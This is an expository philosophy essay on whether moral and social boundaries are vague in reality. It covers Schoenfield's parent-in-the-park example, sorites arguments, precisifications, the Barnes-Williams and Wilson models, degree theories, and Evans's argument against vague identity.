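# Ontic vagueness: whether moral and social boundaries are unsharp in reality, and what follows for judging harm

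## Borderline cases and where their vagueness might come from

A word is usually called vague when it has unclear cases, as "bald", "heap" and "tall" do. Moral words such as "permissible", "wrong" and "harmful" seem to have unclear cases too, and people care more about whether an act is wrong than about whether a man is bald. Philosophers disagree about whether unclear cases come from how people speak, what they know, or how things are. Vagueness that comes from how things are is called ontic, and if moral words are vague in this way, the line between right and wrong is itself blurred.

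In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) describes Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter play in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. It is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or 31, or 32. The answer depends heavily on how many other adults are around and how mature the child is, but even with all of that fixed, no single second seems to turn a permissible lapse into an impermissible one.

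A look of about half a minute is a *borderline case* of "permissible", meaning that the word neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. The looks from one second to 300 form a *sorites series*, which goes from a clear yes to a clear no through cases that each barely differ from the next. Schoenfield uses "borderline case" as a neutral term that leaves open why the case is unclear. Others build one explanation of vagueness into their description of it. Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 dictionary definition traced the uncertainty to the speaker's indeterminate habits of language, and Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, explains borderline baldness by the failure of our concept and our linguistic practices to specify an exact number of hairs.

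### The sorites argument

The name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) reports that historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. For Darryl the argument has 300 premises:

- Premise 1: Looking away for 1 second is permissible.
- Premise 2: If looking away for 1 second is permissible, then looking away for 2 seconds is permissible.
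- Premise 3: If looking away for 2 seconds is permissible, then looking away for 3 seconds is permissible.
- And so on, with one premise for each added second.
- Premise 300: If looking away for 299 seconds is permissible, then looking away for 300 seconds is permissible.
- Conclusion: Looking away for 300 seconds, which is five minutes, is permissible.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, which derives "q" from "p" and "if p, then q". It also works in reverse. If five minutes is too long, so is one second less, and repeating this step eventually leads to the conclusion that Darryl may not blink.

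In classical logic, a conditional is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. The natural response, rejecting one of the conditional premises, therefore means accepting that there is a last permissible second, which is hardly easier to believe than the conclusion.

Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* gives a version with higher stakes. The first premise is that it is permissible to terminate a single-cell zygote rather than a cat. The second is that if this is permissible at one moment of the zygote's development, it is permissible a millisecond later. The conclusion is that it is permissible to terminate a three-year-old child rather than a cat. The second premise is a generalization that replaces billions of separate conditionals. Philosophers seldom use such arguments to defend their conclusions. According to Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the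 Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, their most prominent indirect use is to show that some predicate has borderline cases, as a step toward a further conclusion.

Borderline cases can also arise when there is no quantity to measure. Dougherty points out that if a morally responsible person typically has rationality, self-governance and the capacity to act on ethical reasons, then someone with only some of these may be a borderline case.

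### Three explanations

On the semantic explanation, the vagueness comes from the word "permissible". English speakers apply it to one-second looks and not to five-minute looks, but their usage doesn't select one precise cutoff in between. Eklund (2008), in *Deconstructing Ontological Vagueness*, borrows a toy model from Kit Fine. Take a new word, "nice1", and stipulate that a number is not nice1 if it is below 13 and is nice1 if it is above 15. The stipulation leaves open whether 14 is nice1, and studying the number 14 further will not settle it. Semantic theorists who follow this model say that usage similarly leaves open whether a half-minute look is permissible.

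Epistemicists hold that there is a last permissible second, perhaps the 34th. Darryl cannot discover which second it is, and on the standard versions of the view, nobody else can either. Timothy Williamson's well-known account explains this ignorance by appealing to small shifts in how a community uses its words. Dougherty finds an early relative of this position in Samuel Clarke, who wrote in the early 1700s that two colours may run into each other so gradually that even a skilled eye cannot find the border. Clarke thought right and wrong could be like that in a few perplexing cases and still differ as completely as white and black.

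On the ontic explanation, morality itself does not settle whether Darryl may look away for about half a minute. Schoenfield uses a test from the metaphysician Elizabeth Barnes, on which vagueness is ontic if it would remain even if we were omniscient and spoke a perfect language. A perfect language contains all and only the predicates needed for a complete and accurate description of fundamental reality. On this view, even if Darryl knew everything and spoke that language, he would find nothing that settles whether he may look away for 34 seconds. Dougherty infers that, oddly, a perfectly precise language would be too precise to describe such a world.

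Ontic and semantic theorists both accept that there is no sharp fact of the matter about where Darryl's time runs out. Of the three camps, only the epistemicists have to deny it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites, most semantic theorists say that there is "no fact of the matter" about which case in a series is the last to which the word applies. Williams (2008), in *Ontic vagueness and metaphysical indeterminacy*, describes a bluish-green chair whose shade, hue and saturation are all perfectly determinate. On the semantic view, there is still no fact about whether the chair is blue, because the rules for "blue" do not cover that shade. Ontic theorists differ about the source of the vagueness. They hold that something about Darryl's half-minute would remain open even if speakers fixed the meaning of every word they use.

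Williams also warns that nobody has shown the three explanations to be exhaustive or mutually exclusive. Some psychological accounts of vagueness do not fit easily under any of them. Mixed accounts are also possible. In Dougherty's example, a theorist might give a semantic explanation for "kitten" and an ontic one for "feline". Barnes, whom Schoenfield quotes, expects almost any plausible case of ontic vagueness to be semantic vagueness as well, since a word can hardly have a settled reference if the world does not settle which property it should refer to. Williams's warning somewhat weakens Schoenfield's argument for ontic vagueness in morality, because she argues by eliminating the other two explanations and concedes that she has not covered every possible alternative.

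### Precisifications and "determinately"

Many theorists reason about borderline cases using *precisifications*, which are admissible ways of making precise everything that vagueness leaves open. Schoenfield considers cutoffs for Darryl that run from 30 to 40 seconds. For simplicity, suppose that only three cutoffs are admissible, 30, 35 and 40 seconds, and that each marks the longest permissible look.

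| Length of look | Cutoff at 30 | Cutoff at 35 | Cutoff at 40 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | permissible | permissible | permissible | determinately permissible |
| 32 seconds | impermissible | permissible | permissible | borderline |
| 37 seconds | impermissible | impermissible | permissible | borderline |
| 50 seconds | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible | determinately impermissible |

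A claim is *determinately* true when it is true on every precisification. A 32-second look is therefore not determinately permissible, even though two of the three cutoffs allow it. Compound claims can be determinate even when their parts are not. "A 32-second look is either permissible or not" and "if 37 seconds is permissible, 32 seconds is too" are both true on all three cutoffs. More surprisingly, "there is a last permissible second" is also true on all three, because each cutoff supplies one, although no particular second is determinately the last.

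The same method shows where the sorites argument goes wrong. Its conditionals are all true on every cutoff, except for the steps from 30 to 31, from 35 to 36 and from 40 to 41, each of which is false on exactly one cutoff. None of these three steps is determinately false. But each cutoff makes one of them false, so the claim that all the conditionals hold is determinately false, and the argument cannot establish its conclusion.

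Supervaluationism identifies truth with truth on every precisification, and most of its defenders give a semantic account of vagueness. Supervaluationists say that there is a last permissible second but no sharp threshold. Critics find this evasive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* raises a worry about its "ontological honesty". Supervaluationists reply that a sharp threshold would need a particular second that is determinately the last, and the table contains none. This reply is consistent, but it requires "there is a last permissible second" to be true when no instance of it is true.

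Philosophers who reject supervaluationism can also use the table. An epistemicist can accept it and add that one of the cutoffs is correct, though nobody can know which. A semantic theorist treats the cutoffs as candidate meanings for "permissible". An ontic theorist can treat them as ways morality could be, with nothing to settle which way it is, and some formal models of worldly vagueness start from that idea. Other logicians do without precisifications and assign degrees of truth between 0 and 1. On the standard rules, if "Donald is bald" has degree 0.5, then "Donald is bald and he is not bald" also has degree 0.5, which many people think is too high for a contradiction.

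### Ambiguity, ignorance, disagreement and relativism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes it from ambiguity, which a speaker can clear up by saying which sense she meant. "Child", for example, is ambiguous between "offspring" and "immature offspring". But she cannot clear up the word's vagueness by intending it to mean "person under eighteen", because her intention does not make that its literal meaning; she has introduced a new, precise term. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead classes lexical vagueness as a form of ambiguity, with one expression standing for many more precise senses.

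Ordinary ignorance has a remedy, at least in principle. Schoenfield imagines a driver who has gone through a junction and wonders whether the light was red. The camera above the junction may have recorded it. By contrast, you can look at a Kidd's Orange Red, an apple whose breeder could not decide on its colour, and measure its reflectance, and still be unable to say whether it is red. Some moral questions that look borderline may only be difficult, however, so there is a risk of giving up on them too soon. "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question with no definite answer, but one can find the tail by tracing down from the rib cage.

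A borderline case need not produce disagreement. Dougherty's example is Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. Two people who both think it vague whether Cornelius is a kitten have not agreed that he is one, but neither asserts what the other denies. In practice, people do tend to disagree about borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites findings from 1978 that people differ over whether an elevator is a vehicle and are inconsistent in their own answers. This pattern is weak evidence of vagueness, because people also disagree about clear cases when they have different information or something to gain.

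Under moral relativism, whether an act is permissible depends on a standard, such as a community's practice. Schoenfield describes a community, Liberal, whose members unhesitatingly call a 50-second look permissible, and supposes that we unhesitatingly call it impermissible. A relativist could conclude that the look is permissible there and impermissible here. Both verdicts would be clear, so the look would not be a borderline case under either standard. Fixing the standard does not remove vagueness either, since some men are borderline cases even of "tall for an eighteenth-century French man".

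### The borderline region has no clear edge either

With three cutoffs, 30 seconds is the longest look that is determinately permissible, and the borderline region begins at 31 seconds. That sharp boundary is an artefact of the example. It is no easier to believe that one second separates the clearly permissible from the borderline than that one second separates the permissible from the impermissible. A new sorites argument arises, because a one-second look is determinately permissible and one more second never seems to change that. Philosophers call this vagueness about where the borderline region begins *higher-order vagueness*. Twilight is a familiar example, since it lies between day and night but nobody can say exactly when it starts. Adding another category between "determinately permissible" and "borderline" only creates two new edges with the same problem.

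Some philosophers regard higher-order vagueness as an illusion. Diana Raffman has pointed out that speakers do not ordinarily talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people also avoid repeating "know" or "million", because the result is confusing, though meaningful. This reply answers the evidence from speech habits but does not show that higher-order vagueness exists. Better evidence is that "borderline" generates its own sorites series. In *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, Bobzien (2013) argues that those who call higher-order vagueness incoherent or non-existent have confused it with a different pattern of borderline borderline cases, and that their objections have no basis once the two are distinguished.

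Higher-order vagueness also separates vagueness from indeterminacy in general, which is the lack of a settled answer. The word "nice1" is indeterminate for 13, 14 and 15, but the edges of that gap are sharp. Eklund takes this as a reason to distinguish the two, and the distinction carries over to the world. Someone who thinks it is now unsettled whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow believes in worldly indeterminacy. But Williams observes that this person may have no reason to think it is ever unsettled *whether* such a matter is unsettled. An open future would therefore not by itself show that the world is vague in the way Darryl's half-minute seems to be.

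## What it would take for the world itself to be vague

Barnes tests for ontic vagueness by assuming that we are omniscient, which removes vagueness that comes from ignorance, and that we speak a perfect language, which removes vagueness that comes from words. Schoenfield defends the test by pointing out that fundamental reality could have been such that its best description used only precise words. If the best description of our world needs vague words, the vagueness is at least partly due to the world. She takes no position on whether the world is vague because of vague objects, vague properties or something else.

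### Repairing the test

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, points out that the test, taken literally, is too easy to pass. He imagines a language with the words "elecuark" and "quarton". By stipulation, one refers to the property of being an electron and the other to that of being a quark, but nobody has decided which is which. Both properties are fundamental, so this is a language for fundamental reality. Yet the claim that some electron is an elecuark is indeterminate. This is because the speakers have left a choice open, as they did with "nice1", and not because anything about electrons or quarks is unsettled.

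Sud therefore restricts the test to *referentially determinate* languages, in which each word either determinately refers to a given thing or determinately does not. On his version, there is ontic vagueness if and only if some such language refers to all and only the fundamental properties and contains an indeterminate claim. He also drops the requirement that we could speak the language, because a perfect language might have more predicates than any human could learn, and that would not make the world vague. For him, the language can be just a grammar and an assignment of referents to words.

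The repair seems to fit Barnes's intentions. Sud cites earlier work in which she describes ontic vagueness as what remains once we have made the content of our language precise. He leaves out omniscience only because he sets epistemicism aside. The condition is needed again once epistemicism is considered, because epistemicists call a claim "indeterminate" when it is true or false but we cannot know which, and even a perfect language could contain such claims.

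To apply the repaired test to Darryl, suppose that permissibility is a fundamental property and that "permissible" determinately refers to it. If someone who knew everything would still find it unsettled whether Darryl may look away for 34 seconds, the vagueness is ontic. A semantic theorist will object to this setup because she thinks there are many similar, precise properties, one with a limit of 33 seconds, one with a limit of 34, and so on. On her view, no vagueness remains once a word determinately refers to one of them.

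### Fundamental facts or any facts

Sud's official version is *narrow* and counts only vagueness in fundamental reality. In a footnote he considers a *broad* version, which counts vagueness in any referentially determinate language, whatever its subject. He has some sympathy for the broad version because vagueness in the nonfundamental world is still vagueness in the world.

The two versions give different results if permissibility depends on more basic facts, such as the risk to the child and the parent's duties. Those basic facts might all be precise, and the reference of every word fixed, while it remained unsettled whether a 34-second look is permissible. This would be ontic vagueness on the broad version but not on the narrow one. Philosophers dispute whether precise basic facts can leave anything unsettled. Kevin Richardson argues that they can, and he calls such indeterminacy derivative,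 meaning that the determinate facts are more fundamental than the facts about what is indeterminate.

The narrow reading also allows for vagueness that fits none of the three explanations. If every word in a vague claim determinately refers to a nonfundamental property, and nobody is ignorant of anything, then the vagueness is not semantic, epistemic or narrowly ontic. The broad reading counts it as ontic. Schoenfield can work with the narrow reading because her robust realist treats moral properties as fundamental, but it is less suitable for social boundaries. Few people think that adulthood is a fundamental property, so the narrow reading would rule out ontic vagueness about adulthood almost by definition.

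### Several precise worlds

Passing the test requires some way for reality to leave a question open. *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy* (Barnes and Williams 2009) proposes a model in which there are two possible states of affairs, that *p* and that not-*p*, and it is unsettled which obtains. Barnes and Williams give the example of Fred, a foetus at an intermediate stage of development, and suppose that it is indeterminate whether he has the capacities that would make him a person. On their view, Fred either has the property of being a person or lacks it, and reality does not settle which. They deny that he has an in-between property of being kind of a person, or that he stands in an in-between relation to the ordinary property.

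Barnes and Williams model this with possible worlds, which they treat as abstract objects that represent complete ways for things to be. If everything is settled, exactly one of these worlds is a candidate for representing reality correctly. If something is unsettled, there are several candidates. A world is a candidate as long as it does not determinately misrepresent reality. The candidates play the role of precisifications, and they give the following truth conditions:

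- *Determinately p* is true when every candidate world represents that *p*.
- *It is indeterminate whether p* is true when some candidate worlds represent that *p* and others represent that not-*p*.

In Darryl's case, we can treat the cutoffs of 30, 35 and 40 seconds as three candidate worlds. These worlds have the same park, child and other adults, but they differ morally. The verdicts are the same as before. For example, it is indeterminate whether a 32-second look is permissible. But the meaning of "permissible" is now fixed, and the candidates are different ways morality could be.

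These truth conditions cannot define indeterminacy without circularity, because they rely on the notion of a candidate, which Barnes and Williams explain using "determinately". They offer the worlds as an aid to reasoning, which readers may treat as a useful fiction. This matters for the objection in *How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory* (2015) that the candidate worlds are only sets of sentences, without the concrete objects that reality contains, so a semantic theorist could accept everything in the description. The formal model does fit both views, but the theory is ontic because it claims that the unsettledness comes from reality, and a semantic theorist cannot accept that claim.

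Robust realism, as Schoenfield defines it, adds a complication because it holds that moral truths are necessary. If the limit in circumstances exactly like Darryl's is 35 seconds, it could not have been 30. The 30-second world then represents something impossible, so it may seem odd to count it as a candidate. Barnes and Williams face the same problem with the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. It may be indeterminate whether the hypothesis is true, but whichever it is, it could not have been otherwise. They solve the problem by making all possibilities precise together, so that on each candidate the hypothesis is either true in every possible situation or false in every one.

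The same approach would work for Darryl. In every possible situation exactly like his, one candidate sets the limit at 30 seconds and another sets it at 35. The limit is necessary on each candidate, but it is indeterminate which limit is the necessary one. This is why, in their logic, "necessarily *p*" does not entail "determinately *p*".

### The last permissible second

On the Barnes–Williams model, even in a vague world, it is determinately true that there is a last permissible second. Let P(*n*) mean that a look of *n* seconds is permissible, and let L(*n*) mean that *n* is the last permissible second, so that P(*n*) is true and P(*n* + 1) is false.

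1. Every candidate world is complete and obeys classical logic. For each *n* from 1 to 300, P(*n*) is therefore either true or false in that world, and never both.
2. P(1) is true and P(300) is false in every candidate world, because these are clear cases.
3. A finite row that starts with "true" and ends with "false" must have a "true" right before a "false" somewhere. Each candidate world therefore has some *n* for which L(*n*) is true.
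4. "For some *n*, L(*n*)" is true in every candidate world, so it is determinately true.
5. The last permissible second is 30 in one world, 35 in another and 40 in the third. No L(*n*) is true in all three, so no second is determinately the last.

If D means "determinately", then D∃*n* L(*n*) is true, but ∃*n* D L(*n*), which reverses the order of D and ∃*n*, is false. Similarly, before a lottery with one guaranteed winner is drawn, it is certain that somebody will win, but nobody is certain to win. Barnes and Williams find the same pattern in the candidate worlds. It is determinate that exactly one of them is correct, but indeterminate which one.

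Barnes and Williams count a claim as true if it holds in the one world that represents reality correctly. One of the claims "30 is the last", "35 is the last" and "40 is the last" is therefore true, though it is indeterminate which. Supervaluationists, by contrast, have to say that "there is a last permissible second" is true without a true instance. Barnes and Williams's model also keeps *bivalence*, the principle that every claim is either true or false. But it still implies that one second makes the difference, so it won't help anyone who turned to ontic vagueness because they could not believe that.

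Schoenfield suggests that if moral vagueness is ontic, certain thresholds may not exist. One of her examples is the deontologist who thinks it is wrong to impose a mild discomfort on one person to save a few lives, but permissible to save a large enough number. Critics say that this view requires an unacceptably arbitrary threshold. On the Barnes–Williams model there determinately is a threshold, so the deontologist cannot answer them by denying that one exists. She can still say that no number is determinately the threshold, and that nobody should expect her to defend one number over its neighbours.

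Epistemicists also hold that there is exactly one last permissible second, and they can accept every line of the derivation by reading "determinately" as a word about what we can know. Williamson pressed a challenge of this kind against a similar semantic theory. Barnes and Williams reply that they take determinacy to be basic, so reading it as a kind of knowledge ignores what they say. The two views differ about a being who knows every truth. Epistemicists think this being would know which second is the last, perhaps the 34th, whereas on the Barnes–Williams model it would be indeterminate which second the being knew to be the last.

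Readers who don't already see how unsettledness differs from ignorance will not learn it from the logic. Barnes and Williams argue that everyone already has an ordinary notion of unclarity, which even young children can apply without a theory of its source. On their account, metaphysical indeterminacy is unclarity whose source is the world, not our representations of it. In *Response to Eklund*, Barnes and Williams acknowledge that Eklund was not persuaded.

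### A general property without a specific version

Jessica Wilson bases her account of metaphysical indeterminacy on a general distinction between properties and more specific versions of them. Red is a *determinable*, and scarlet and maroon are two of its *determinates*. Normally, anything red is some particular shade of red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, in Wilson's 2013 account a state of affairs is metaphysically indeterminate in some respect when it involves an object that has a determinable property but, at some level of detail, has no unique determinate of it.

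The world itself can be vague because there are too many determinates, which Wilson calls a "glutty" case, or because there are none, which she calls a "gappy" case. Mount Everest is a glutty case. It has a boundary, but many overlapping masses of rock each supply a precise one, and none is uniquely the mountain's. Tomorrow's sea battle may be a gappy case. There may be grounds now for the battle to have some outcome but no grounds for any specific one.

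Calosi and Wilson (2018), in *Quantum metaphysical indeterminacy*, contrast Wilson's account with the Barnes–Williams approach. Barnes and Williams hold that it is indeterminate which precise state of affairs obtains, whereas Wilson holds that it is simply true that an imprecise one obtains. Her account therefore doesn't need a "determinately" operator. Any meaningful claim about which properties something has is plainly true or false, and classical logic is unchanged.

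One could extend the account to Darryl by treating the limit on how long he can look away like Everest's boundary. His situation has the general property of having such a limit. It may have a unique version of this property at a coarse level, such as a limit somewhere between 20 seconds and a minute, but it has no unique version to the nearest second. Perhaps the limit is 30 seconds relative to a strong concern for the child's safety and 40 relative to a stronger concern for the parent's freedom.

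However, this extension conflicts with classical logic. If each claim of the form "a look of *n* seconds is permissible" is plainly true or plainly false, step 3 of the derivation applies directly to reality. There is a last permissible second, and there is a plain fact about which second that is. Darryl's situation then seems to have a unique limit after all.

A better extension applies the account to each look separately. The general property is having a moral status, and its specific versions are being permissible and being impermissible. A 34-second look would have a moral status without uniquely having either version. "This look is permissible" and "this look is impermissible" would then both be plainly false. Suppose this holds for looks of 31 to 40 seconds. There is still a longest permissible look, at 30 seconds, but a 31-second look is neither permissible nor impermissible, so no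 permissible look is just one second shorter than an impermissible one.

On this extension, "some second is the last permissible one" is true, and a particular second makes it true. Morality then has two sharp lines around a middle region instead of one sharp line between right and wrong. We also have to distinguish "not permissible" from "impermissible", which most people treat as the same thing. Barnes and Williams designed their theory to avoid a middle category of this kind.

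### Degrees of permissibility

Degree theories allow a thing to have a property to some degree, rather than simply having or lacking it. Suppose that looks of up to 30 seconds are permissible to degree 1, and that the degree falls by 0.1 with each further second until it reaches 0 at 40 seconds. A 32-second look is then permissible to degree 0.8, and a 35-second look to degree 0.5.

Degrees can describe the world as well as language, though many philosophers treat them as part of a theory of language. Smith and Rosen (2004), in *Worldly Indeterminacy*, argue that the "fuzzy" view of vague words already implies that there are vague properties. If "permissible" refers to a property that a look can have to degree 0.5, the intermediate degree belongs to the look as well as to the word. Vague objects require something more. Smith and Rosen say that an object is indeterminate in some respect, such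 as colour, if and only if it is a borderline case of a maximally specific property, such as one exact shade. A bluish-green chair with a definite shade is therefore not indeterminate in colour, even if it is a borderline case of "blue". Similarly, a look that lasts exactly 35 seconds has a definite length, and only its permissibility is a matter of degree.

How true it is that there is a last permissible second depends on how degrees combine. On the standard rules, "not *p*" has degree 1 minus the degree of *p*, "*p* and *q*" has the lower of the two degrees, and "some *n* is such and such" has the highest degree of any instance. The claim that 30 is the last permissible second combines "a 30-second look is permissible", which has degree 1, with "a 31-second look is not permissible", which has degree 0.1, so the claim has degree 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the 31st second and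 0.3 for the 32nd. The highest value is 0.5, which the 34th and 35th seconds share, so "some second is the last permissible one" is only half true, with degree 0.5.

The rules also weaken the sorites argument in an attractive way. On one common rule for conditionals, "if 32 seconds is permissible, then 33 seconds is permissible" has degree 0.9, because its second part is only 0.1 less true than its first. Each step through the borderline region is almost true, which explains why each one is tempting, but the small losses add up. The drawback is that "A 35-second look is either permissible or not permissible" also has degree 0.5, although classical logic treats it as a logical truth.

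A degree theorist can keep the classical truths by combining degrees the way probabilities combine. The degree to which a second is the last permissible one is then the drop in permissibility right after it, which is 0.1 for each second from 30 to 39. Only one second can be the last, so these ten degrees add up, and "some second is the last permissible one" has degree 1, even though no particular second is the last to a degree above 0.1. This resembles the result of the Barnes–Williams model. But the degree of a compound claim no longer depends only on the degrees of its parts, and that dependence was much of the appeal of the standard rules.

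### What each model assumes and how it treats the edges

| | Barnes and Williams | Wilson | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic notion | reality's being unsettled between *p* and not-*p* | having a general property with no unique specific version | having a property to an intermediate degree |
| Logic | classical and bivalent | classical and bivalent | nonclassical on the standard rules |
| "Some second is the last permissible one" | determinately true, but no second is determinately the last | plainly true of a particular second, if the account applies to each look | half true on the standard rules, fully true on probability-like rules |
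| Edge of the borderline region | can be indeterminate | sharp, unless something else blurs it | sharp, unless the degrees are themselves indeterminate |

Wilson's basic notion is the most familiar of the three, since we need the distinction between red and scarlet anyway. She can use it to explain indeterminacy, which Barnes and Williams have to take as basic. But she has to give up the usual view that anything with a general property has exactly one specific version of it at each level of detail. Barnes and Williams compare their basic notion to tense and necessity, which some philosophers also regard as irreducible features of reality. The degree theorist needs a graded version of having a property, which is close to the in-between relation that Barnes and Williams refuse to posit for Fred. One can also doubt that having a property to a degree is a kind of vagueness, since if a look is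 permissible to degree exactly 0.5, that seems to be a settled fact about it.

Barnes and Williams do not define truth as truth on every precisification, as supervaluationists do. If they did, Calosi and Wilson say, their approach would have to give up some classical rules of inference, such as contraposition. On the supervaluationist definition, "a 37-second look is permissible, but not determinately permissible" can never be true, yet its negation is not a logical truth. This breaks the classical rule that we may deny whatever leads to a contradiction. Barnes and Williams allow the sentence to be true, as it is if the 40-second world is the correct one, so they can keep the rule.

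The main advantage of the Barnes–Williams model over the other two is how it handles higher-order vagueness. A critic may complain that it replaces two sharp categories with three, since every look is now determinately permissible, determinately impermissible or indeterminate. Barnes and Williams reply that accepting this claim does not commit them to a settled fact about which of the three categories a look falls into, just as accepting that every look is permissible or not permissible did not commit them to a settled fact about which it is.

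They can model the reply by letting the set of candidates vary from world to world. Suppose there are worlds with cutoffs at 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 seconds, and each world's candidates are itself and its immediate neighbours. If the 35-second world is correct, the candidates are the 30-, 35- and 40-second worlds. A 30-second look is permissible in all three, so it is determinately permissible. But the 30-second world's own candidates include the 25-second world, where a 30-second look is impermissible. Because the 30-second world is itself a candidate, it is indeterminate whether a 30-second look is determinately permissible. The critic can raise the same complaint about the new categories and get the same reply, but the theory then needs notions like "determinately indeterminately determinate", which are hard to grasp.

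Barnes and Williams also describe a way to stop this at the start, which one of them finds attractive. If indeterminacy is not a third status that a look can have, perhaps it makes no sense to ask whether a look has that status determinately. But then "determinately" could not combine freely with "necessarily" or "some". Even "no second is determinately the last" would be hard to state, because it would take 299 separate denials, starting with "it is not determinate that 1 is the last permissible second".

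Wilson's model has no similar resource, because it makes every claim about a look's moral status plainly true or false. She could say that the edges of the middle region look blurred because the word "permissible" is also semantically vague, but then part of what puzzles us about Darryl would have a semantic explanation. A degree theorist has to say which second is the last that is permissible to degree exactly 1. The example used 30 only because it needed some number. The degree theorist may answer that many assignments of degrees are equally good and that nothing settles which is right. But that is another claim of indeterminacy, and the degrees in any one assignment cannot explain it.

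## Whether vagueness in the world is coherent and whether any has been found

The models of worldly vagueness all assume that some matters can be unsettled in reality itself. Evans (1978), in the one-page paper *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, argued that this makes no sense for objects. He rejected the idea that some objects have fuzzy boundaries as a matter of fact, so that it can be unsettled whether one object is identical to another.

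### Evans's proof

Williams (2006), in *Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity*, describes a case in which identity seems vague. Bob suffers a massive trauma that destroys his character. Bill, the person who emerges from the treatment, has enough physical and psychological continuity with Bob that he may well be Bob, but not enough to make it clear that he is. Whether we may punish Bill for Bob's crimes could depend on the answer. If ∇ means "it is indeterminate whether", *a* is Bob and *b* is Bill, Evans's proof runs as follows:

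1. ∇(*a* = *b*). It is indeterminate whether Bob is Bill.
2. Bill therefore has the property of being indeterminately identical to Bob.
3. ¬∇(*a* = *a*). It is not indeterminate whether Bob is Bob.
4. Bob therefore lacks the property of being indeterminately identical to Bob.
5. *a* ≠ *b*. Bob is not Bill.

Lines 2 and 4 restate claims about Bill and Bob as claims about which properties they have. Line 5 relies on the contrapositive of Leibniz's law. The law is that if *a* is *b*, then *a* and *b* have all the same properties, so if one thing has a property that another lacks, they are two things.

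Evans says that line 5 contradicts line 1, but this needs a further step. Line 1 is the claim that it is unsettled whether Bob is Bill, and on the Barnes–Williams model a claim can be true while its truth is unsettled. To get a contradiction, Evans needs the stronger claim that Bob is *determinately* not Bill. He remarks that this follows if "definitely" obeys the modal logic S5, in which whatever is indeterminate is determinately indeterminate. Lines 1 to 5 prove the conditional "if it is indeterminate whether Bob is Bill, then Bob is not Bill", and a proven conditional is determinately true. Given line 1, S5 makes the first half of the conditional determinately true as well, so the second half is also determinately true.

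Heck (1998), in *That There Might Be Vague Objects (So Far as Concerns Logic)*, objects that using S5 begs the question, because it rules out higher-order vagueness. In S5, we could remove all vagueness from what we say by putting "determinately" in front of every sentence, and someone who thinks the world is vague has no reason to believe that. Heck suggests that Evans relied on a rule that lets us infer "determinately *p*" from "*p*", but not while reasoning from a temporary supposition. Without that restriction, we could suppose *p*, infer "determinately *p*", and conclude that if *p* is true, it is determinately true. The same would hold for not-*p*, so nothing could be indeterminate. The restricted rule still lets us infer "determinately, Bob is not Bill" from line 5, which contradicts line 1.

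Barnes and Williams cannot accept even the restricted rule, since they separate truth from determinate truth. But Heck also derives a result that needs neither this rule nor S5. If lines 1 to 5 are sound, it can never be *definitely* true that it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*. A believer in vague identity would then have to say that no pair, including Bob and Bill, is a clear case of it. Williams thinks some cases would be clear. He adds that the proof is a problem even before it reaches a contradiction, because it implies that Bob didn't survive in any case where his survival is vague, which someone who calls it vague would not want to accept.

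### Lewis's reading and the price of each reply

Some identity statements are obviously vague. Many overlapping masses of rock are equally good candidates for being Kilimanjaro, and if we name one of them K1, it is indeterminate whether Kilimanjaro is K1. Evans's proof may therefore seem to rule out vague statements that clearly exist. David Lewis replied in 1988 that readers had misunderstood the proof. According to the University of Manchester's commentary on his letters, he saw it as ultimately an argument for a semantic view of vagueness.

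Lewis's point relies on an analogy with contingency. It is contingent that the number of planets is eight, but no number is contingently identical to eight. If there had been more planets, "the number of planets" would have referred to a different number. Similarly, if it is unsettled which mass of rock "Kilimanjaro" refers to, the statement "Kilimanjaro is K1" can be indeterminate without any object being indeterminately identical to K1. The proof then fails at line 2. A believer in vague objects cannot give this reply, because she holds that the name refers determinately to a vague mountain, so the proof is a problem only for her.

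Lewis also thought that anyone can escape a refutation, so philosophers do better to agree on what each escape requires a person to accept. The survey *Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity* concludes that a defender of vague objects can object to every step of Evans's argument.

One reply to the proof is to deny that "being indeterminately identical to Bob" stands for a property. Williams thinks this only delays the problem, because the proof can be restated without properties. Bill is one of the things that are indeterminately identical to Bob, and Bob is not, so Bill and Bob are still distinct. Williams prefers to say that the names fail to refer determinately because of how the world is. Macbeth does everything a speaker should do when he says "that dagger", but he fails to refer because there is no dagger. Similarly, we might do everything needed to name Bill but fail to pick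 out a determinate person because it is indeterminate in reality which person is there. The statement "Bob is Bill" would then be vague because of the world. The drawback is that this does not defend vague instances of the identity relation itself, which is what many people thought they were defending.

Barnes (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy, identity and counterparts* that the proof is invalid if we interpret "determinately" using counterpart theory. On that theory, an object exists in only one possible world, and what could have been true of it depends on its counterparts, which are similar objects in other worlds. Williams notes that different names can make different kinds of similarity relevant. If the same is true of "determinately", what is determinate about a person could depend partly on what we call him, and a semantic theorist would welcome that.

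Other philosophers reject the contrapositive of Leibniz's law. In a model with two candidates, suppose Bob is Bill on one and not on the other. Lines 1 and 3 hold on both candidates, but line 5 holds on only one, so if truth means truth on every candidate, the proof has true premises and an untrue conclusion. *Is Vague Identity Incoherent?* (1989) also finds the proof invalid on a supervaluational approach. But on the candidate where Bob is Bill, a single person seems both to have and lack the property of being indeterminately identical to Bob. Heck thinks it might be indeterminate whether Bob and Bill share all their properties. It is much harder to accept that they might be the same person even though one has a property the other lacks.

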